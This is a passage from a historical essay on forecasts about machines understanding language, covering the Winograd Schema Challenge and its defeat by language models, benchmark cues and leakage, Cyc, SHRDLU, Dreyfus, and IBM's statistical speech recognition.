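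*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which the demonstration is an appendix, devotes a section to the "overestimation" of statistics. Bar-Hillel was thinking mostly of statistics about neighbouring words, and he had a better example against those than the famous one. Little John's story contains the word *toy*, which probably occurs near mentions of playpens far more often than near mentions of fountain pens, so a program might choose the right meaning of *pen* by association alone. But a program that chooses the writing tool in *The pen was in the inkstand* because *inkstand* is nearby will wrongly choose it again in *The inkstand was in the pen*, which contains exactly the same words.

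### Councilmen, demonstrators and a trophy

Terry Winograd used a similar device in his doctoral thesis, published in 1972. In *The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence*, the word *they* means the councilmen. With *advocated* in place of *feared*, it means the demonstrators. Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers must be relying on what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing permits.

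In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test built from such pairs. He wanted an alternative to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because programs could get through conversations with jokes and evasions. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set out the design. Its simplest example is *The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big*. The program has to say whether *it* refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing *big* with *small* changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

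The examiner shows the program one version of each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one version and wrong about the other, so it will score 50% on average, the same as guessing. This holds for any clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes.

The changing word can give the answer away, so the designers excluded two kinds of pair. *The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant* is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because *it was going so fast* is also too easy, since people associate racecars with speed. The designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called the remaining pairs "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much.

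Levesque and colleagues made a testable forecast in print before 2015. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of *feared* and *advocated* would let a program switch its answer about the councilmen. They expected a successful system to need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and thought the most likely route was to write that knowledge in a formal language and program the machine to reason with it. But they added that if statistical methods over large bodies of text worked better, "so be it".

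Some of their colleagues made a different forecast. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding at all. Two months later, Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues later quoted these forecasts, with some chagrin, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

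### The scores

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016, with a cash prize for human-level performance. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' web page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, lists four contestants, while Kocijan and colleagues count six systems. The opening round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns from books, which are easier to collect than Winograd's pairs. The best entry, a neural network, got 58% right. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge that covered only the examples already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The organisers cancelled the next round, and the sponsor later withdrew.

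A 2019 program's reasoning procedure solved 84% of the test when people prepared the sentences and the background knowledge for it, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The reasoning worked well enough, but the hand-built approach got stuck because it still needed people to prepare the input, much as Bar-Hillel would have expected.

Language models improved much faster. Kocijan and colleagues collected these scores on the standard set of 273 sentences:

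| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Neural language model built for the purpose | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on such sentences | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on about 41,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

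Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa are networks trained to fill in missing words. People scored 92% on 143 of the same sentences, so by the end of 2019, three years after the contest, machines and people did almost equally well on the test.

Hovy's forecast came true almost exactly, because Vid Kocijan, who built the May 2019 system, was a graduate student. Hofstadter's is harder to judge. He expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and the extra training that raised RoBERTa to 90% was a bit like such a trick. But GPT-3 did nearly as well, though nobody built it to resolve pronouns.

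### Cues and leaks

Some of the 273 sentences contained hidden cues, which makes high scores less meaningful. Researchers found 37 that a program could solve by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get *it* repaired. A program could choose the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler cues by deleting the two candidates from each question, which made it unanswerable. The trophy sentence became *doesn't fit into because it is too large*. They also gave credit only when a model got both versions of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. RoBERTa, trained on similar problems, solved 79% of the intact pairs and still solved 40% of the altered ones, including the trophy pair, which it may have memorised because the example is so famous.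 So cues were helping, though they don't seem to account for most of the score.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) already offered a cleaner test. Online workers wrote tens of thousands of new problems, and a program then removed those with detectable cues. The program trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of RoBERTa's numerical representations of the sentences, and discarded sentences that the classifiers got right at least three-quarters of the time. One discarded sentence described a monkey who loved the balls and ignored the blocks *because he found them exciting*. A program can work out that "them" refers to the balls by matching "exciting" with "loved", since both words are positive.

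People got 94% of the remaining problems right. The best models got between 59% and 79%, depending on how many similar problems they had trained on. Elazar and colleagues then tested six models from 2018 and 2019 without any such training, on a version where the model had to choose between words like *large* and *small*. None beat guessing on WinoGrande pairs. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from training on similar problems rather than from earlier training on general text.

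This conclusion was fair for those models but did not hold for later ones. A system with extra training reached 91% on WinoGrande by 2021, and GPT-4 later got 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. WinoGrande also had faults. Kocijan and colleagues found one item in which the reader is told that a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and must then decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

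A separate problem is that test sentences can leak into the text that models learn from, since both are on the web. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences resembling the test items. BERT got 79% of items right where they found a similar sentence and 70% where they found none. RoBERTa got 92% and 86%, though the 86% represents 18 correct answers on only 21 items.

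Exact copies of the test sentences didn't help, because a copy of *The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy* doesn't reveal who *he* is. But in a similar sentence, *Tom couldn't lift Melissa because she was so heavy*, the pronoun's gender shows that Melissa is the heavy one. A model that uses the sentence about Melissa to interpret the one about the man and his son has hardly cheated, since it has learned from ordinary text that the heavy person is usually the one who can't be lifted. Bar-Hillel thought this sort of fact would have to come from an encyclopedia.

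More recent results are less encouraging. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the problems so that the answer came at the end. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 sentences from the original challenge, and from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande. Memorised wording could explain part of this, but models whose training text contained none of the WinoGrande items also got worse. The rewording also changed how the researchers scored the answers, which may have affected the results, and they tested open models from 2022 to 2024, well behind the best systems of 2026. Leaked test questions are a concern for newer systems too. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions they sampled from a public test of academic knowledge, though they estimated that this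 raised accuracy by only about three to five percentage points.

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, were among those who declared it defeated in 2022. They and their co-authors accepted that they had been wrong to assume a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do, but they saw little evidence that the winning models had reliable common sense. They were right not to infer too much from the score, since RoBERTa could match a pronoun to a noun but couldn't hold a conversation. Still, someone who took the score as a sign that training on text was working would have predicted the next four years better than someone who dismissed it as an artefact.

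### Saba and the missing text

Walid Saba, who founded a language-understanding company, revived Bar-Hillel's argument in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, published in The Gradient, he wrote that people leave out whatever they can assume everyone knows, so understanding them means recovering the missing text. He argued that machine learning is "not even relevant" to this task, for three reasons.

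One of Saba's arguments is that learning from data and understanding language are contradictory, because learning compresses data while understanding uncompresses what someone said. But in Shannon's guessing game, the guesser uses knowledge of English to reduce a passage to a list of numbers, and an identical twin uses the same knowledge to rebuild it. A model that has learned the regularities of a huge body of text has a good deal of that knowledge.

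Saba also relied on the sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big or too small. *Big* and *small* occur in the same contexts about equally often, he argued, so the two versions are statistically equivalent and no statistical method can tell them apart. By then language models had been telling such pairs apart for two years. His argument works against a program that counts neighbouring words, but a language model can take the whole sentence into account. He also estimated that a machine would need to see about 40 million variations to learn the pattern, because it would have to learn about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. But much of what a neural network learns about suitcases carries over to briefcases, and Miller and Chomsky made the same mistake in their argument about the billion parameters. Even 40 million sentences of 15 words would be only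 600 million words, a tiny fraction of what Llama 3.1 was trained on.

Saba's remaining reason comes from logic. *Aristotle* and *the tutor of Alexander the Great* refer to the same man, but someone can know that Aristotle was Greek without knowing that Alexander's tutor was. Saba believed that neural networks must treat the two expressions as the same because they work on numbers. Networks treat them differently, because their numbers depend on how people use an expression and not only on what it refers to.

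Saba's other test case was a request to a database for any retired BBC reporter who was based in an East European country during the Cold War. The program has to work out that *during the Cold War* refers to when the reporter was based there, and that any East European country counts. Turning such a request into a formal query is programming, which is among the things language models now do best. Saba held that understanding must be "absolutely correct", so a model that is right nearly every time would not satisfy him, though few people who write database queries would meet that standard either.

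### Understanding without behaviour

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" is often grouped with these forecasts. It begins with a similar example, in which a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers know that he didn't. Searle accepted that a machine could answer that question, which Bar-Hillel would have doubted, but denied that the machine would understand the story.

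Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

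Searle assumes from the outset that the answers are perfect, so his argument isn't a forecast of what machines will be able to do. A machine that gave perfect answers would fit the case he described, so a critic has to attack the reasoning instead. The most common objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

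Levesque and colleagues answered instead that a system without understanding was highly unlikely to produce such complex behaviour and still fit inside the universe. Presumably it would need something like an enormous list of ready-made replies. If they are right, a machine of ordinary size that converses well probably does understand, so its performance is relevant evidence. Searle would not have accepted this, whatever the machine scored on a test.

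Winograd also became a sceptic. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, argued that computers cannot understand language. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. What counts as water depends on why someone is asking, and Winograd and Flores thought that nobody could write down all the relevant circumstances in advance. They therefore expected a program to fail whenever a conversation moved beyond what its designers had foreseen.

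This was a good forecast about the programs of 1986, including the kind that Winograd had written. It fails for language models. Nobody had to write the circumstances down for them, and they cope with many situations that no designer foresaw. But Winograd and Flores also argued that to speak is to take on commitments, and that a computer can't take on any. Better performance doesn't refute that argument. A language model can write a promise to repay a loan by Friday, but the lender still needs a person or a company to hold to it.

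## Forecasts from hand-built language programs

In 1986 Winograd argued that no programmer could foresee enough, giving up on a method he had helped make famous. From the 1950s to the 1990s, people who built language programs by hand saw small programs work and expected them to keep working as they added words, rules or facts. They often gave dates, and nearly all passed without the promised result.

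### Six rules for Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University led the linguistic work with the linguist Paul Garvin.

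Plumb (1954) explained the method on the front page of the *New York Times*, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*. Each word had codes for reversing its order with a neighbour, for inserting or omitting words, and for choosing among English meanings. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, became "constitutes" in a sentence about international understanding as a factor in politics, but "appears" in one about Vladimir turning up for work late in the morning. Someone had to foresee both uses and write codes to separate them, which was manageable because Dostert and Garvin had also chosen the sentences.

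Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might well be achieved in important fields of several languages. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a purpose-built translating machine on the same schedule. Plumb pointed out that the existing computer could store about a million five-letter words, while the largest Webster's dictionary had 600,000 entries.

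This comparison treats translation as a storage problem, but the harder problem is that words affect each other's meaning and order. A vocabulary of 250 items makes about 31,000 pairs, and one of 600,000 makes about 180 billion. Most pairs never interact, but people would have had to find all the ones that do.

Dostert's five-year forecast ran out in January 1959. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to review the field. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going from machine-readable text to a useful translation without a human translator or editor. By this definition there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee wrote that "none is in immediate prospect".

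The report was influential for its size, which Hutchins (1996) gives as 34 pages plus 90 of appendices. According to Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, a translation company's summary, the committee found human translation cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers, presumably because every reader loses time on clumsy machine output, while the translator is paid only once.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a standard textbook as saying that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Pangeanic thinks the impact has been exaggerated, since some work continued, notably at Wayne State University. ALPAC's verdict was correct as a forecast but modest, because it covered only the near future and left open which methods might eventually succeed. The committee wanted linguists to use computers more, because language data were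 overwhelming in quantity and complexity, but it had in mind tools for scholars rather than programs that learn.

### A world of blocks

Winograd developed SHRDLU during his doctoral work at MIT. The program could handle many sentences, but only about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm that could move them. Its database contained every fact about this world.

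In a well-known demonstration of SHRDLU, the user typed *Find a block which is taller than the one you are holding and put it into the box*. The program first used its grammar to pick out the verb and the noun phrase, then turned the noun phrase into a small procedure that searched for a block taller than whatever was in the robot's hand. To do this, it had to work out that *one* meant a block and *you* meant the robot. Because *it* could refer to either block, SHRDLU used rules about where the candidates stood in the sentence to choose the taller one, and displayed that assumption to the user.

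SHRDLU then worked backwards from the goal. Before the hand could put the taller block in the box, it had to pick the block up, which required an empty hand and nothing on top of the block. So the arm put down what it was holding, cleared the top of the taller block if necessary, picked the block up and found space for it in the box. SHRDLU recorded these steps, so if the user asked why it had moved something, it could name the goal that the move served.

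SHRDLU could also use its knowledge of the table to resolve ambiguous grammar. *Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box* can mean that the pyramid is on a block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on it. The program looked for a blue pyramid on a block, and if there was none, it tried the other reading. This was, on a very small scale, the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had thought no program could have.

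Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, hoped researchers could build a collection of such "micro-worlds" and work up from them to the real one, but that didn't happen. SHRDLU could conclude that no blue pyramid was on a block because its database covered everything in its world, but no database covers everything in the real world. Its word meanings were also procedures written for blocks. A user could tell SHRDLU that he owned the blocks that were not red, and it would answer questions about which ones were his, but it had no definitions of buying, lending or stealing. Programmers would have had to add these and make them work with their existing code.

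The inventor Danny Hillis visited the laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found the field in "explosive growth". In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hillis recalled that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

Winograd changed his mind gradually. He first looked for a better way to write knowledge down, and in the mid-1970s he and Daniel Bobrow designed a language called KRL to do this. In 1976 he complained that programs like SHRDLU were too literal, because they assembled meaning from words piece by piece, whereas a listener works it out from hints. He also held long discussions with two Berkeley philosophers, Searle and Hubert Dreyfus. By 1986 he thought the whole idea of writing the knowledge down was the problem, and he later turned to designing software for people to use.

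### Priming the pump

Douglas Lenat concluded from the same failures that nobody had put in enough knowledge. In the 1970s he had written AM, a program that started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped producing interesting results. A successor that could invent new rules of thumb had the same problem. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense.

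Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, expected a big enough store of knowledge to fix two problems with the programs of the day. The programs were brittle, so they failed when a problem was slightly different from what their builders had planned for, and adding knowledge took too much labour. A bigger store would help with both because "the more we know, the more we can learn". Someone who has already described lions can describe tigers by copying the entry and changing a few details, and a larger store is more likely to contain something close enough to copy. The program could also use analogies. If the store recorded that medicine is like warfare, the program could take a rule about infiltrating an enemy and suggest a medical version.

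In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat argued that programs would change in kind, not just improve, once they passed certain thresholds. At first people would enter all of a program's knowledge. As that store grew, the program would begin to interpret written English with help, then without it, and then learn by reading. He compared this process to priming a pump.

Two sentences that John McCarthy suggested to the team show how much there was to enter: *Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened.* A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To reach the same conclusion, Cyc needed entries stating that people react only to events they are aware of, that nobody can be in two places at once, and that news of famous people reaches their enemies. The team then asked why people pass on news, and ended up entering a chart of human motives, including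 curiosity, vengeance and self-importance.

Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding a one-volume encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, and they allowed roughly a decade. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they assumed each person would encode one paragraph a day. They also said what results would count against them, which few forecasters did. In 1985 each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles, and said that if it didn't, their picture of common sense was wrong. They would rethink the entire project if they could not encode one example of each of the 400 or so types of article within a few years.

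By 1990 the team had shifted its effort from what the articles stated to what they left unsaid, which made these tests harder to apply. The forecasts continued, and *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, collects them from decades of papers and interviews.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Very few people ever used Cyc |
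| 1991 | In 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts, Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff | About a million assertions in 1995, entered by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc would start learning by reading and discovery within ten years | People were still entering or checking its knowledge in 2005 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |

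Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-made axioms, roughly one every twelve minutes. They included the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Gaps were hard to notice until the program produced an absurd conclusion, such as that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting. The staff had correctly entered that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

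In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described it as ready for commercial use after 31 years. According to Liu, Cyc ended up with 30 million rules, took 2,000 person-years and cost 200 million dollars, and there is no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. Cyc was large enough by Lenat's own estimates. He had put the necessary size at about ten million facts in 1991 and a million axioms in his 1995 account, and Cyc passed both without starting to learn on its own.

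### A bet on size

Lenat was closer to the truth than most of his contemporaries in one respect. He thought that the field's clever small programs were a dead end, that a machine needs an enormous amount of world knowledge, and that enough of it would bring abilities nobody had programmed. This resembles the prediction that scale would work, but he wanted to scale up the number of statements people wrote in logic.

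The number of hand-written statements depends on how many people a project can pay to write them. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions were equivalent to ten words of English, the total would be 300 million words, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 50,000 times as much. This comparison is a little unfair to Cyc, because one assertion can replace many others. Lenat pointed out that a single rule about occupations rarely overlapping saved him from entering a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". Even so, no company could have hired 50,000 times as many people, whereas language models learned automatically from text that already existed.

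Cyc also became harder to run as it grew, because each new assertion gave it more to search through. The staff kept adding specialised reasoning programs, eventually more than a thousand, each quick at one kind of problem. By 2007 they had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general reasoning program switched off, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently.

Lenat had considered having programs learn from text and rejected the idea as a "free lunch". His 1995 article repeats Bar-Hillel's example of the pen and Winograd's of the demonstrators, and adds one in which Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into a teacup. Japanese uses different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the water boiled before Mary poured it into the teacup. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions".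 He believed a program had to understand text to learn from it and needed knowledge to understand it, so people had to supply the knowledge first.

Lenat was right that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to read well, but he was wrong to think it needs that knowledge before it starts. A network trained to predict the next word can begin by guessing blindly and pick up the knowledge as its guesses improve.

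Shortly before he died in August 2023, Lenat published a paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus in which he was still defending Cyc. They argued that language models produce plausible text but can't be trusted to reason, whereas Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each premise came from. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that he wanted to build an engine like Cyc into language models, a hybrid that Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* also describes. The point about checkable reasoning is a good one, but the proposal was a retreat from his 1995 forecast that hand-entered knowledge would make reading possible, since he now needed a language model to do the reading.

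Other judgements of Cyc are kinder than Liu's. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that people had thought the project "incredibly courageous, gutsy", and that many new ideas came out of it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) fully agreed that AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world, but took Cyc as evidence that logic alone is not enough. The economist Robin Hanson was still defending the approach in 2008. Some researchers still want something like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru et al., 2025) proposes a new shared store of knowledge, and Leora Morgenstern, who helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, is one of its 32 authors.

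### Dreyfus and the rules for using rules

Hubert Dreyfus had predicted most of this. In 1965, while teaching philosophy at MIT, he wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He looked at work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each he saw impressive early results followed by unexpected difficulty. Researchers took the early results as progress towards their final goal, which Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

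Dreyfus also needed a reason to think the stall would last, since extrapolating from a stall is no safer than extrapolating from a success. In 1965 he argued that people do several things that step-by-step search does not. In his view, a chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and is drawn to the part that matters without checking every piece. Similarly, a listener tolerates an ambiguous word and narrows its meaning only as far as the conversation requires.

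Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, added an argument about rules. A rule applies only in certain situations, so a program needs another rule to recognise those situations, and that rule has exceptions too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation. They have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some things stand out as relevant before any reasoning starts. He concluded that common sense is mostly skill and that nobody can turn it into a list of facts.

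Cyc later ran into a very similar regress. One of Lenat's axioms was that people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. This is false in total darkness or during heart surgery. Lenat's solution was to put each assertion in a "context" that listed its assumptions. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels deep in a hierarchy, and even a trained person could take several minutes to choose the right one.

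Dreyfus made his critique when Herbert Simon and Minsky were publicly expecting general machine intelligence within decades, and many in the field treated him as a crank. He made himself easier to dismiss by remarking in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, but this didn't help his reputation. Muehlhauser, who read the early debates fifty years later, calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of its time. He guesses that he would have found it persuasive, but he isn't sure because he knows how things turned out.

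Dreyfus correctly predicted that programs built from explicit rules and facts would stall, and his reason was largely right, but he didn't predict that programs that learn from examples would take over. In his early work he criticised programs that manipulate symbols by rule and said little about those that learn. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed them in a 1988 essay as an alternative that the field had abandoned too early. But they thought that networks, too, had a very long way to go, and doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the human brain's structure, and perhaps a human body and culture as well.

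The time estimate was fair, since it took more than thirty years. The conditions were wrong, at least for language, because language models have no bodies or childhoods yet usually pick out what is relevant in a conversation. Dreyfus might have answered that they got this ability from the people who wrote their training text, who did have bodies and childhoods. That would explain their success, but he had not suggested beforehand that a machine could acquire so much of a way of life by reading about it.

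### A false track

Eugene Charniak came to doubt hand-built language programs after working on them himself. His 1972 MIT thesis was about programs that would understand children's stories. In one story, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and Penny tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take *it* back. A child would know that *it* is the new kite. A program would need to know about presents, shops and why people return things, and Charniak tried to find a way to write that knowledge down.

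He switched to statistics in 1992, early in the field's own shift. In 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave him its lifetime achievement award, and he called his acceptance lecture "The Brain as a Statistical Inference Engine". According to an announcement by Brown University, where he taught, he said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the mathematics of their subject rested on logic. He said this in hindsight, but he had acted on it nineteen years earlier, setting aside two decades of his own work.

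## Forecasts from measured error rates in speech and translation

When Charniak switched to statistics in 1992, Jelinek's group at IBM had been using them for twenty years. The group would run a program on a fixed set of test sentences, count its mistakes, change the program and count again. This settled arguments that demonstrations couldn't, but a count only showed how good a method was at the time. Forecasters still had to judge how error rates would change, and people looking at the same numbers made very different predictions.

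### Pierce's phonetic typewriter

In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, John Pierce published a two-page letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people follow speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing much of it, rather than by recognising each sound or even each word. Furui (2015), in a Japanese article with the same title, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train on which native speakers of English can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine for typing out whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless its intelligence and knowledge of language were comparable to a native speaker's.

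He compared most of the people trying to build one to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", as Liberman quotes him in the obituary *Fred Jelinek*. He said they would build an elaborate program, watch it fail in some obscure way and learn nothing definite, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Accuracy figures didn't impress him either, because a program that got 95% of words right with a small vocabulary and a few speakers might do much worse when conditions changed.

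Bell Labs, where Pierce was a senior executive, stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it several years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. For about a decade, most other American companies and universities kept to small vocabularies of separately spoken words, or stayed out of the field.

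John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, drafted a reply in November 1969 but never published it. He granted that typing out speech in standard English often takes understanding, but argued that nobody yet knew how much a program could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone. He also argued that a program that takes spoken commands has an easier job, because it can rule out commands that wouldn't make sense. The best programs of the day recognised 100 words with 95% accuracy. McCarthy thought that a computer ten times as fast and a few more years of work might make such programs useful for controlling a computer by voice. For anything harder, he expected to connect speech programs to research on meaning once that research was ready, though he admitted it was moving even more slowly than work on speech.

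McCarthy was closer to right about limited uses, and Pierce was right that sounds alone are not enough. Neither considered that counting words might give a machine some of a native speaker's ability to guess, although Shannon had measured that ability at Bell Labs in 1951.

### Choosing the most probable words

IBM took up speech recognition partly because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and speech promised to use a lot of computing. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 talk, Jelinek recalls that he phoned in 1972 to ask for a summer job and was running the speech group by the end of the summer.

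Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, the field that grew out of Shannon's 1948 paper. They treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker starts with some words, W, but the listener receives only a sound, A, and has to work back to W. A program should therefore choose the words that are most probable given the sound. Bayes' rule breaks this probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

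P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every W, so the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would make this sound, which the group estimated from recordings. P(W) is the probability that someone would say W at all. A language model estimates P(W), and IBM's model did so from counts of three-word sequences.

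Suppose a customer in a noisy restaurant asks for a *glass of wine*, but it sounds a bit more like *glass of vine*. Say the probability of the sound is 0.03 if the last word was *vine* and 0.01 if it was *wine*. In the text that supplied the counts, *glass of* occurs 1,000 times, followed 200 times by *wine* and once, through a misprint, by *vine*. The score for *wine* is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and the score for *vine* is 0.03 × 0.001, or 0.00003. The program chooses *wine* without using any rules about drinks.

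The next customer asks for a *glass of kefir*, a sequence that never occurs in the text. A plain count gives it a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the program cannot choose *kefir* however clearly the customer says it. This is why the counts need smoothing. The group's first method was to blend how often a word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. Suppose these get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *kefir* makes up one in 100,000 of the words that follow *of* and one in a million of all words. Its smoothed probability is

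0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000031

*Kefir* now has to fit the sound about 40,000 times better than *wine* to be chosen. That is quite possible, because the two words sound nothing alike.

The group had expected to use something related to English grammar, and Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to them, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, so they counted three-word sequences instead, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested. By 1984 they had a program that could transcribe sentences from IBM's internal correspondence in nearly real time. Its vocabulary was 5,000 words, and the speaker had to train it first and pause after every word.

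IBM's group also invented perplexity, to compare their task with a rival's. In 1971 ARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a six-year project on understanding spoken sentences such as *How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?* ARPA declared the project a success, but Jelinek calculated that its grammar had a perplexity of only 2, against about 7 for the artificial grammar IBM had started with. Jelinek thought the best program in ARPA's project was Dragon, by the graduate students James and Janet Baker, which used statistics in the way most like IBM's. The others relied on templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, and he later persuaded IBM to hire the Bakers.

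At a workshop in 1988, Jelinek said that whenever he fired a linguist, the system's performance improved. The remark became famous in the field, in several versions, and he later gave a talk called *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005) to correct the impression it had left. In the comments on his blog post *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, Liberman (2010) recalls that Jelinek's favourite word for n-gram models, his own alternative, was "moronic". Jelinek wanted people to do better than these models, but thought it would be hard to do provably better.

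Liberman argues that this method answered Pierce's complaint, because running competing systems on the same test, with the scoring method fixed in advance, is an experiment even if nobody understands why one system wins. From 1986, Charles Wayne, who managed the agency's new speech programme, made research groups compete this way. Many complained that it was like going back to kindergarten, but small improvements accumulated for decades.

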